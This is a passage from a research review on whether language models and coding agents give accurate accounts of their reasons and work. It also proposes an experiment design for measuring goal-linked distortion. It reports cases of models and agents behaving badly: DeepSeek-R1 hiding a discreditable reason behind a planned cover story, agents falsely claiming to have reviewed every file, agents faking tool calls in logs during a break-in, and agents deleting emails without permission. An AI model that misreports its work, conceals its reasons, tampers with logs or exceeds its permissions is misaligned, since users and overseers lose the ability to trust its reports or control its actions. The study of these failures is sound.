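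Some of the disclosure rates are probably too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the follow-up question when the item was missing, but their total of 30,000 replies includes every run with an inserted reason. In some of those runs Einstein was still on the list, so the model had no omission to explain. This matters most for DeepSeek-R1. If all its disclosures came from lists that omitted the item, its disclosure rate would rise from 35% to 63% for harmless reasons, but only from 5% to 7% for discreditable ones.

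### Whether the models could still read the reason

If the models could still read the inserted reason when they answered the follow-up question, they can't have forgotten it. But they may not have been able to read it, since DeepSeek's own servers, for example, ignore reasoning traces from earlier turns. Hao and colleagues say they appended the question to the conversation, and the two full conversations they publish include the earlier trace, but they don't state that every run kept it.

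The disclosures themselves are better evidence that the models could read the discreditable reason. For at least one of the 50 lists, each model admitted it in 24% or more of its replies. A model that could not see the reason would be unlikely to guess that it had left someone out because it hated humans. All three models could therefore read the reason in at least some runs, and probably in all of them if the researchers used the same procedure throughout. The low rates mostly show that the models did not report the reason, rather than that they could not remember it. Anyone who read the trace could have given the right answer, so the models did worse than the outside observers in Nisbett and Wilson's test would have.

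In one of the published conversations, DeepSeek-R1 knowingly hid why it had left Einstein off a list of scientists. In its trace for the follow-up question, it wrote that it had excluded him out of resentment towards humanity, added "I can't reveal that irrational bias", and planned a cover story. It then told the user that the list favoured scientists who made their mark later in the century.

In the other conversation, the model did not mention hatred in its second trace. It described its list as intentionally provocative and looked for ways to justify it. This is closer to confabulation, although the model could have read the real reason.

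Both conversations began with an instruction that the model's thinking was private and that the user couldn't see it without permission. This instruction may explain why a model kept its reasons to itself, but it can't explain why Qwen3-235B disclosed one kind of reason four times as often as the other, because it covered harmless and discreditable reasons equally.

The researchers also varied where they put the hateful reason for omitting Lincoln when they asked DeepSeek-R1 for the five most important American presidents. They put it in the user's message, the developer's instructions, or the trace. When the reason was in the user's message, the model said it had left Lincoln out because the user told it to. In the other two cases, it cited historical criteria instead. The model may be more open about reasons that the user has already seen, or about choices that it can attribute to someone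 else, but the researchers describe only one example of each placement, which is too few to tell.

### Deception and simpler explanations

Hao and colleagues looked for signs of deception in Qwen3-8B by measuring how closely its activations during the follow-up replies matched those for three traits. Researchers can find a trait's activations in much the same way as those for a concept such as bread. The table gives the highest correlation for any item.

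| Trait | After a discreditable reason | After a harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Evil | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Dishonesty | 0.41 | 0.41 |

They conclude that the false explanations are systematic rather than incidental. That may be right, but the pattern is not necessarily deception. The match was closest for sycophancy, and a polite reply to a user who has noticed an omission might look sycophantic even if it is honest. The figures are also almost the same for both kinds of reason, though a model has much more to hide when the reason is discreditable.

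The most important test of the argument would be a comparison with honest replies, but the researchers report none. They could have made one, because Qwen3-8B disclosed the harmless reason in about 700 of its 5,000 replies. If dishonesty scored just as high in those replies, the measurement would not be evidence of lying.

DeepSeek-R1's written plan to mislead the user is stronger evidence, but it too has a less worrying explanation. The inserted text gave the model the voice of a character who hates humans, and a model that continued in character would naturally write about secrets and cover stories. The model did mislead the user, but it might not have done so without that character.

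Models that protect their image would produce this gap between harmless and discreditable reasons. The gap was large in all three models, even when counting only the lists that omitted the item. But the two kinds of reason also differ in other ways. The discreditable ones contain hostile language, which developers train models not to produce, and they are bizarre. Misuse by pseudoscientists could plausibly keep a name off a list, so a model that merely picked the most sensible explanation would also report the harmless reason and ignore the hateful one.

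Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing reasons that are sensible but discreditable, or harmless but silly. One list in the experiment was of famous drinks companies. A sensible but discreditable reason for omitting Coca-Cola would be that a rival had paid for the omission, and a harmless but silly one would be that its name contains a hyphen. Models that protect their image should admit that the hyphen was the reason but hide the payment, while models that look for a sensible explanation should do the opposite.

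Even that experiment would not vary the model's goal in explaining itself. Neither did the original, in which Hao and colleagues changed the reason behind the model's answer.

### Answers that a model takes to be its own

A model also treats an answer differently when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible answers to each of 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. In most versions, they then showed Gemma an answer supposedly from another model, along with that model's accuracy, and let Gemma answer again. Sometimes Gemma could see its first answer, and sometimes the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

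Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the other model supposedly disagreed, these rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%, respectively. Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although it contained no new information about the city.

Simple copying doesn't explain this effect. In an easier task, where Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these substituted answers, but only 8.8% of its own. The effect also doesn't seem to come from text in the context outweighing what a model knows from training, because it was just as large when the questions were about invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the context.

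The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. If Gemma had treated its first answer purely as evidence about the latitude, it should have given a similar model's answer about as much weight.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for self-consistency, but it could also be a habit without a goal. In most conversations, a speaker's later remarks agree with their earlier ones, so a model trained on such text may stick to anything labelled as its own. The researchers varied whether the answer was presented as Gemma's own, but they didn't vary Gemma's goals or ask it for reasons. Still, people who ask a model to explain an answer nearly always present it as the model's own, and these results suggest that this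 alone could make the model more inclined to defend the answer.

Criticism had the opposite effect. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice raised it only about 1.1 times as much as the rule would justify. A user who sounds doubtful might therefore get a different explanation from one who sounds satisfied.

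A tendency to favour one's own choices could also affect how a model remembers the options. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, adapted experiments in which people recall which features belonged to which option. They measured how differently models assigned good features to the options they had chosen and those they had rejected, with zero meaning no bias. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.32, GPT-4o 0.12, Qwen3-235B 0.07 and DeepSeek-R1 0.06. The last two scores are smaller than their reported standard errors, so this measure provides only weak evidence of bias in those models.

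Zhuang and colleagues think that models learn the bias from text in which people give good reasons for whatever they chose. To counter this, they trained the models on 2,500 examples, some of which evaluated the same feature both in a chosen option and in a rejected one. GPT-4o-mini's score then fell to −0.07, and the other three models' scores fell to 0.03 or less. Prompts were less reliable than this training. Asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o-mini's score but raised Qwen's from 0.07 to 0.28.

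If the researchers are right about the cause, the models are making the same guess that could explain the human results, and that guess requires no wish to defend the choice. The experiment can't show whether models have such a wish, because it varied which option the model had chosen but not the model's goal.

### False statements about what a model chose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested fifteen models for something like choice blindness. Each model picked the better reply in each of 200 pairs of chatbot replies and explained why. Wu then falsely told the model that it had preferred the other reply, and asked what made that one stronger.

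Nine of the models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. People missed far more of the swaps in Wu's human version, 91%, but unlike the models, they couldn't look back at what they had chosen.

Some models that accepted the statement contradicted themselves. DeepSeek-V3, for example, first called one reply unhelpful and repetitive. After Wu told the model that it had preferred that reply, it called the same reply focused and clear. Models were more likely to accept the statement when their original preference was weak.

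In another version, the models' first response contained only the label of the reply they preferred, with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, one accepted it less often, and six still rejected it nearly every time.

Wu concludes that some models detect the error by matching text, not by monitoring themselves. But DeepSeek-R1 still had access to the label it had given, so it had not lost track of its choice. It no longer had its argument for that choice, and without one it may have been easier to go along with the user.

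Going along with the user is a serious alternative explanation to confabulation for these results. In a third version of the experiment, Wu described the model's choice correctly but explicitly pressured the model to abandon it. About half of the thirteen models in this analysis gave in at least 91.4% of the time. A model that defends a choice it never made may therefore still be able to identify its actual choice.

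Pressure may change a model's goal by making pleasing the user more important. But in Wu's experiment, pleasing the user always meant giving up the original choice. A changed-direction test would also need a user who was pleased when the model kept its original choice.

### Essays that change a model's opinion

People who write an essay against their own views often move towards the position they argued for, especially if they believe they chose to write it. Psychologists usually attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o.

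The researchers had the model write an essay praising Vladimir Putin, an essay criticizing him, or an essay on another subject. In half the conversations, they told it which essay to write. In the other half, they said it could choose freely between praise and criticism, but one kind would be more useful to them. They then told it to set the essay aside and rate Putin from its general knowledge. The table shows its average ratings in standard deviations, each from 150 conversations.

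| Essay | No choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Praising Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Another subject | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Criticizing Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

After GPT-4o wrote an essay, its ratings moved strongly towards the essay's position, and they moved further when it had supposedly chosen freely which essay to write. The shifts were much larger than those researchers usually find in people.

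Lehr and colleagues accept that an essay in a model's context may simply make later text favor the same view. They argue that this can't explain the effect of free choice, which they take as a sign that GPT-4o has something like a self. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the essays to check whether free choice had led to better ones, and found that differences in quality did not explain the result.

However, the offer of a choice is also part of the text in the model's context. Someone who agrees to praise Putin when they could have refused probably likes him more than someone who was ordered to. A model that has learned how people write could reproduce that difference without having a self to keep consistent.

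This experiment comes closer than most to varying a goal, because the two essays give GPT-4o opposite tasks. But it measured the model's present opinion, not its account of an earlier one. To test that, researchers could ask GPT-4o to rate Putin before it writes the essay, then delete the rating from the context and ask the model what rating it gave. If the ratings it reported shifted towards the essay's position, it would be making the same error as the students who misremembered their old opinions on busing.

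### Training models to want opposite things

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used rewards to train some copies of Llama 3 8B to prefer safe options and others to prefer risky ones, then instructed each copy to follow the opposite preference. As training progressed, copies in both groups increasingly ignored the instruction and wrote reasoning that twisted it to support the preference they had learned.

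Howe and Carroll studied reasoning as it happens, so their models had nothing to recall. But the result affects how much we can learn from checking a later report against a trace. If the reasoning in the trace is already slanted toward what the model learned to prefer, the model can repeat it accurately and still give a slanted account.

### Explaining a mistake

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, found that models almost never made excuses when a user pointed out a mistake, which is evidence against the idea that they always try to look good. Lee showed six models three short exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written in a formal, cautious style, and three of the models attributed that answer to an adult more than 80% of the time. Lee then revealed the real ages and asked the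 models what had led to their choices.

The models blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of their 603 explanations. That figure slightly overstates how readily they accepted blame, because in some sessions they had made no mistake. When Lee presented the answers without any background, the models matched all three correctly in 83 of 219 sessions. But the three least accurate models made mistakes in 108 of their 126 sessions without background, and they blamed something other than themselves in only 3 of their 341 explanations across the whole study.

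DeepSeek V4 seemed the most self-critical. It used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. When given no background, it was also the least accurate model, matching 23% of the answers correctly, and the most confident, averaging 88% confidence. How well a model describes its mistakes is evidently a poor guide to how often it makes them.

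These explanations don't flatter the models, but they may still serve a goal. A user who has just corrected a model will probably prefer an apology to an excuse, and one who asks about a missing scientist will probably prefer a sensible criterion to a declaration of hatred. A tendency to say what a polite and helpful assistant would say could produce both the confessions in Lee's study and the cover stories in Hao's. Neither study can show whether that tendency is a goal or a habit. Lee varied what the models were told about the exam answers but didn't vary their goals.

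Lee's method of counting words and phrases is also rough. A model can mention stereotypes without admitting that it used any, and the count could miss an unusual excuse. The models gave a brief reason for each match before they learned the real ages. Comparing those reasons with the later explanations would be a better check, because it would show whether the models were reporting what they had said at the time or inferring why someone might make that mistake, as any reader could.

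## What AI agents say about work they have done

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools to open files, run commands and change code. When it finishes, it writes a report, which is often all its user reads. The tools log each step, so researchers can check the agent's account against the log. These reports mostly describe actions rather than reasons, but agents write them during ordinary work, without a researcher planting a reason or lying to them about what they chose.

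### Reviews checked against the log

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on a set of tasks called OverclaimBench. Overclaiming means reporting work that the agent's own log shows it did not do. Each task asked an agent to review a folder of files, write a one-page brief and explain how much it had covered. The folders ranged in size from 100 files of code to 519 documents from a software team's backlog.

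Eight commercial models ran in their developers' own coding tools, and four open models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each of the five tasks 20 times, except Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of them. This left 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Another language model then judged the reports from those runs and classed 80.4% as misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention that anything was missing. The table includes the models with the lowest and highest rates.

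| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| All twelve models | 774 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 80.4% |

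Some of the false claims were specific. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files and wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample". But in another run, Opus 5 said it had read only 74 of the proofs line by line and described a group of 113 unread ones as the main gap in its report.

The researchers had planted one to four serious defects in each folder. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that left files unopened and didn't mention it missed 42.0%.

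The false claim probably didn't make the reviews worse. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the evidence, but only 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted they had not seen everything missed the most defects, 76.8%, but their users knew there was more to check. These agents missed more partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hard to spot.

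### Why forgetting is a weak explanation

The largest folder would have filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the commercial models, so an agent writing its report should normally still have had the record of what it had opened in its context. An agent that has opened only one of 240 proofs also has very little to remember. Smyth and colleagues could not rule out that context limits affected the open models.

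Some agents passed part of the reading to subagents, which are further copies of a model that each work on a share of the task. The researchers counted whatever the subagents read, but the main agent saw only what its subagents sent back, so it may have had no information about which files they skipped.

To test whether delegation caused the misleading reports, the researchers ran six of the models another 1,200 times, telling them to use subagents in half the runs and forbidding it in the other half. Agents working alone still gave misleading reports of 80.7% of their incomplete reviews, so delegation can't be the main cause.

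With subagents, the share of incomplete reviews that had misleading reports rose to 93.8%, but the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600. Misleading reports therefore fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%.

An agent working alone could also have failed to check whether it had opened every file. The log doesn't show files it never opened, so the agent has to compare the files in the folder with those it opened. If it doesn't, it may write what people usually write at the end of a finished review. That would be closer to confabulation than to lying. OverclaimBench doesn't distinguish the two, because the researchers chose not to judge intent.

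In a smaller test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. The model seems to have used general knowledge to reconstruct what it expected the proof to say, even though the real text was available. The researchers offer this as an interpretation, not an established mechanism.

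They also suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, because the people or programs grading them can't always tell whether the agent did the work. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Of the incomplete reviews by the three GPT-5.6 models, which came out later, 93.6% were misleading. This doesn't show that the training had no effect, because nobody tested the same models without it.

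If training taught agents to aim at looking finished, their errors might be linked to that goal. OverclaimBench can't show this because it never varied the agents' goals. It also counted only overstatements as errors. When an agent had opened every file, the software marked the run as complete without checking the report, so an agent that read everything and claimed to have read half would have counted as accurate. One that read 80 files out of 100 and reported reading only 50 would have counted as honest about not finishing. Understatement may well be rare, but the study provides no figure for it to compare with overstatement.

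The rates also don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made the folders large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

Checking reports against logs also requires logs that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. The agents expected a scoring program to read their logs, and METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs. A developer who starts grading reports against logs could give other agents a similar reason to tamper with the logs.

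### Complaints from real use

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported the state of its work. In one, the agent said that all ten tasks were complete. In the next message, the developer reported an error that occurred because the database lacked a column the new feature needed.

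This is a broader category than overclaiming. The agent may have done everything it listed and been wrong only about whether the result worked.

The sessions came from developers who chose to make their logs public and were probably more enthusiastic about these tools than most. The larger problem is that an episode counted only if the developer noticed something wrong and complained in the chat, so the data would omit false reports that convinced the developer. The data probably also omit reports that understate an agent's work, since developers have little reason to complain that an agent did more than it said.

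Forgetting seems to have played a small part. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of all episodes to lost context, such as an agent failing to carry forward an earlier decision. But causes are hard to infer from a conversation, and the researchers could not determine the cause in almost half the cases of misreporting.

Misreporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while episodes overall became less frequent. The growth was not statistically reliable within code editors or command-line tools taken separately. Some of it may therefore reflect a move towards command-line tools, where misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in editors.

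In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents mishandling a task. Of these, 679 (10.3%) concerned agents that misrepresented what they had done. People tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and the researchers don't treat these figures as estimates of how often each failure happens. The 10.3% also can't be compared directly with Tang's 22.58%, because they are shares of different sets of complaints, and neither is a share of all the work that agents did.

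Complaints also rely on memory, and Mittal and colleagues found that users recall these failures poorly. When the researchers asked 73 experienced users to describe a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific failure of the kind under study, and the answers together covered just 14 of the 23 types found on Reddit.

The researchers then showed each person short scenarios of five types of failure and asked whether they had experienced anything similar. At least one person had for each type. Of the 16 people who read about an agent that flattered its user or apologised too much, 13 had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often people recalled a type of failure unprompted was unrelated to how often they recognised it in a scenario.

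The scenarios worked much like the category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment. Some people may have said yes because a scenario sounded familiar, although they could also answer that the scenario was plausible but had never happened to them.

### What developers report

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing how they tested it and what risks they found. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They add that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding work.

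Some of Anthropic's figures look much better than those from OverclaimBench, where Fable 5 was misleading about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports results from the Fable 5 card for a test in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, Fable 5 4.6% and Opus 4.8 3.7%. The blog's figures are second-hand and may not be right.

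Both results could be accurate. A failing test produces an error message that the model can read, but no message appears when the model leaves a file unopened. Training could teach a model to report visible failures without teaching it to check for work it skipped.

The overall verdicts in system cards are a poor guide to this fault. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Yet in OverclaimBench, 82.7% of Sonnet 5's incomplete reviews were misleading. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. Opus 5 had the lowest misleading rate of the twelve models in OverclaimBench, but that rate was still 59%.

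### Agents that continue from their own summaries

When an agent works for so long that it runs out of context, the software usually prompts the model to summarise its history, deletes the original and lets the model continue from the summary. This is a closer match to selective retention than deleting a reasoning trace, which removes every reason in it, because the model selects what to keep in the summary.

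In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent disobeyed an instruction more often when a summary of its history omitted it. They asked the agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the software summarised its history. A scripted message then asked it to continue, and it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries had kept the instruction to wait. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75.

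The researchers also inserted instructions into long conversations on other subjects, and the summaries kept only 17% of these instructions on average. In one set of conversations, the better summarisers kept about 90% at 10,000 tokens, but much less as the text grew to 100,000. Much of this loss looks like ordinary forgetting, since it depended on length and the instructions had little to do with the rest of the conversation.

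*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given a total of 269 instructions before a summary. The summaries dropped 19% of the instructions overall, but they dropped some kinds far more often than others.

| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to do the work | 35.9% |
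| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

If an agent started with ten instructions about what to build and ten about what to leave alone, its summary would keep about nine of the first kind and six of the second. Everything in the summary could be accurate and the balance would still be wrong, as with Omar's reasons for taking the job.

The losses also build up. In another experiment, agents had to recreate a computer program while following three rules against cheating. The first summary left out about one rule on average, and the tenth about two, because each new summary drew on an earlier one that already lacked some rules. This happened even though the software's instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist. The models differed widely, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51.

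Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep what they need to continue the task, and that they can continue without the rules, though not correctly. If so, this is goal-relevant memory, unrelated to flattery. But repetition might explain it equally well. An agent mentions a feature repeatedly as it builds it, while a rule may appear only once, at the start. Wang and colleagues noticed that instructions in real coding tasks survived more often than most of the ones the researchers inserted, and that agents had sometimes restated the real instructions while working.

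Salle also suggests that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to repeat it in its summary, which is closer to motivated memory. In the experiment, cheating began before the first summary, so omitting a rule from a summary can't have started it. The researchers did not test whether cheating made agents more likely to leave rules out of their summaries.

Notes that an agent saves for later sessions have a similar weakness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which software rewrote stored memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the software kept a claim but lost the source's limits on how to use that claim.

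All these tests concern instructions and claims. Summaries may preserve the reasons for an agent's decisions even less well, so an agent that later has to explain a decision may have to reconstruct those reasons. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) argues that a prose summary erases the links between what an agent explored and what it then did, which the agent would need to revisit its reasoning. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the summary instruction from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The instruction lists progress, "key decisions made", constraints, next steps and any data needed to continue, but not the reasons behind the decisions or the options the agent rejected.

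Codex also presents the summary to the model as the work of "another language model". Gemma changed answers more readily when they were attributed to a different model, so this label might make an agent less inclined to defend its earlier decisions. But Gemma was answering simple questions, not explaining long projects.

None of these studies gave agents with opposite goals the same history to summarise, and published tests that do so are hard to find. It is therefore unclear whether an agent trying to defend a decision would keep different reasons in its summary from one trying to find fault with it.

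## How to measure goal-linked distortion in a trained system

Researchers can easily design an experiment that gives agents the same history and opposite goals. In an invented example, an AI agent has spent an hour deciding whether a company should use database X or database Y for a new product, and has chosen X. Its log contains ten considerations that favour X and ten that favour Y. The researchers want to know whether the agent's later account of that hour depends on its current goal.

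1. The researchers fix the log, so every copy of the agent starts from the same text.
2. They assign goals at random. Half the copies learn that their next job is to persuade the rest of the company to adopt X, and half that it is to persuade the company to adopt Y.
3. Each copy writes notes of limited length for its own later use. The software then deletes the log from its context.
4. The researchers ask each copy to list everything it considered when it made the choice, for and against, whether or not it still agrees.
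5. Judges who don't know the copies' goals compare each list with the log.

Howe and Carroll found that a goal can slant reasoning as it happens, so the log has to come before the goals. The log also ensures that there is something to remember, whereas Shkolnikov's models reported secret choices they had never made. The wording in step 4 makes it harder for an agent to treat the question as a request to justify its choice.

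| Goal | X-supporting items mentioned | Y-supporting items mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Promote X | 70% | 40% |
| Promote Y | 50% | 60% |

An item is goal-congruent if it supports the agent's current goal. Copies promoting X mention 70% of X items and 40% of Y items, while copies promoting Y mention 60% of Y items and 50% of X items. On average, the copies mention 65% of congruent items and 45% of incongruent ones, so the goal effect is 20 percentage points. Averaged over both goals, the copies also mention 60% of X items but only 50% of Y items. The goal can't explain this 10-point advantage for X. Perhaps the agent discussed X at greater length or stands by its original choice.

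Testing only one goal would have given the wrong estimate of the goal's effect. Copies promoting X favour X items by 30 points, because the goal's effect adds to the advantage for X. Copies promoting Y favour Y items by only 10 points, because the advantage for X works against their goal. Both groups mention 55% of all the items, so a simple measure of completeness would show no difference between them.

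A third group with no stake in either database would show whether a goal adds congruent items or removes incongruent ones. If that group mentioned 60% of X items and 50% of Y items, the goals would be adding and removing items equally. If it mentioned 70% of X items and 60% of Y items, the goals would only be removing incongruent items.

Neither choice of database makes the agent look better, so this version tests for goal-relevant memory. To distinguish this from motivated memory, researchers could tell some copies of the agent to look for flaws in their choice of X. Remembering the case for Y would then help those copies with their task but make their choice look worse.

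One account from each copy would not be enough, because software usually picks tokens partly at random. Shkolnikov gave two open models a twenty-line equipment log and asked them yes-or-no questions about it. The models mostly gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one, but where the settings allowed the software to pick the false one, about one answer in five was false.

### How much the notes explain

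The researchers can also score the notes against the log. Suppose the notes contain 80% of the congruent items and 60% of the incongruent ones, and the agent can mention only items in its notes. If it reports 65% of all congruent items and 45% of all incongruent ones, it reports about 81% of the congruent items in its notes (65/80) and 75% of the incongruent ones (45/60).

The account favours congruent items by a ratio of 65 to 45, or 1.44. The notes contribute a factor of 1.33, and reporting contributes a factor of 1.08. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum:

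ln(65/45) = ln(80/60) + ln(81.25/75)

0.368 = 0.288 + 0.080

Retention therefore explains about 78% of the log ratio, and reporting explains the remaining 22%. A remedy that only evened out reporting would still leave a gap. If the agent reported 80% of its notes of both kinds, its account would include 64% of the congruent items and 48% of the incongruent ones, a difference of 16 percentage points.

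The calculation treats notes and reporting as separate stages, which may be too simple. An agent might give a congruent item a full sentence in its notes and an incongruent one two words, then overlook the shorter note when reporting. The scoring would attribute the omission to reporting, although it began in the notes.

Swapping the notes would test this. Before giving their accounts, some copies promoting X would receive notes written by copies promoting Y, and the reverse. Any slant toward the writer's goal comes from how the notes were written, and any slant toward the goal of the copy giving the account comes from how it reports them. Omar's case had the same structure, because his goal changed after he stored his reasons.

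Other copies could keep the full log while they answer. If they still favoured congruent items, lost information could not be the reason, though they might have overlooked some of the text.

### Adding false items

An agent may leave an item off its list and still recognise it. Researchers can check this with a recognition test that includes false items, as Green and colleagues did with people. The false items have to be plausible, or the agent could reject them without remembering anything. Other runs of the same decision are a good source, since the agent will have raised some points in them that it didn't raise in this one.

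Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, applied a standard method from the study of human perception to models' reports about themselves. The method separates how well someone can tell real items from false ones (sensitivity, written *d′*) from how readily they say yes (the criterion, written *c*):

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

*H* is the hit rate, the share of real items the agent claims to have considered. *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of false items it claims to have considered. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.842 and 20% becomes −0.842. A negative criterion means the agent tends to say yes, and a positive one means it tends to say no. An agent that says yes to everything has a perfect hit rate, but its sensitivity is zero because it also claims every false item.

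Suppose a second agent, whose notes kept both kinds of item equally well, produces these results:

| Items | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-congruent | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Goal-incongruent | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |

The agent claims to remember more of the congruent items, both real and false, but it tells real items from false ones equally well whether they are congruent or incongruent. Its higher hit rate for congruent items therefore reflects a greater willingness to claim them, not better memory. Its account is likely to include arguments for its goal that it never considered and to omit arguments against that goal. Green and colleagues found a weak version of half this pattern in people's memory for criticism of themselves.

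The first agent should perform differently on this test because its notes lost more of the incongruent items. Suppose it recognises everything in its notes and says yes to a fifth of all other items. Its hit rates will then be 84% for congruent items and 68% for incongruent ones, with a false alarm rate of 20% for both. Its sensitivity is 1.84 for congruent items and 1.31 for incongruent ones, which correctly reflects the greater loss of incongruent items.

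The system's criteria also differ (−0.08 and +0.19), even though it guesses equally readily about both kinds. Researchers should therefore interpret a difference in criterion as a difference in willingness only when sensitivity is about the same.

Even then, they can't tell whether the agent is lying. An agent that gives an answer that suits its goal might be honestly unsure and lean toward that answer, or it might know the right answer and withhold it. The agent's confidence can provide further evidence. Ferrara asked eight open models whether someone had altered their internal activity, and none answered better than chance. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer, but it was less confident when there had been an alteration. Given one altered run and one unaltered run, choosing the one with lower confidence would have identified the altered run about 65% of the time.

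Ferrara also checked that the test could detect a real ability. A model trained to report these alterations classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered runs correctly. The database experiment needs a similar check. Researchers could instruct one group of copies to leave out a third of the incongruent items, then see whether the omissions show up in the judges' scores.

### Whether it matters whose reasoning it was

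An agent might give a slanted account of its reasoning for causes unrelated to the reasoning being its own. To find out, researchers could give another model the same log and the same goals, let it write notes, and ask it what the agent had considered. If the second model's accounts had the same 20-point effect, the simplest explanation would be that models with a goal summarise any text this way. The agent's account would still mislead its users, but it would not be evidence that the agent treats its own reasoning differently from other text. This test applies Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers to error as well as accuracy.

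The other model might be better or worse at summarising. A second control avoids that problem by giving the same agent the same log but telling it that the log belongs to someone else. A similar label made a large difference to Gemma. In the database example, this control would also help explain the 10-point advantage for X. If the advantage disappeared under the new label, the agent had probably been favouring X because it had chosen it. If the advantage remained, the arguments for X may just have been more prominent in the log.

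Researchers also need to know how much an agent could get right without remembering anything. They could ask copies with no log or notes to guess what an agent making this choice would have considered. Those guesses would show what the agent can reconstruct by deciding again, as Sawa's players did when they repeated their guesses.

### Rewarding accuracy

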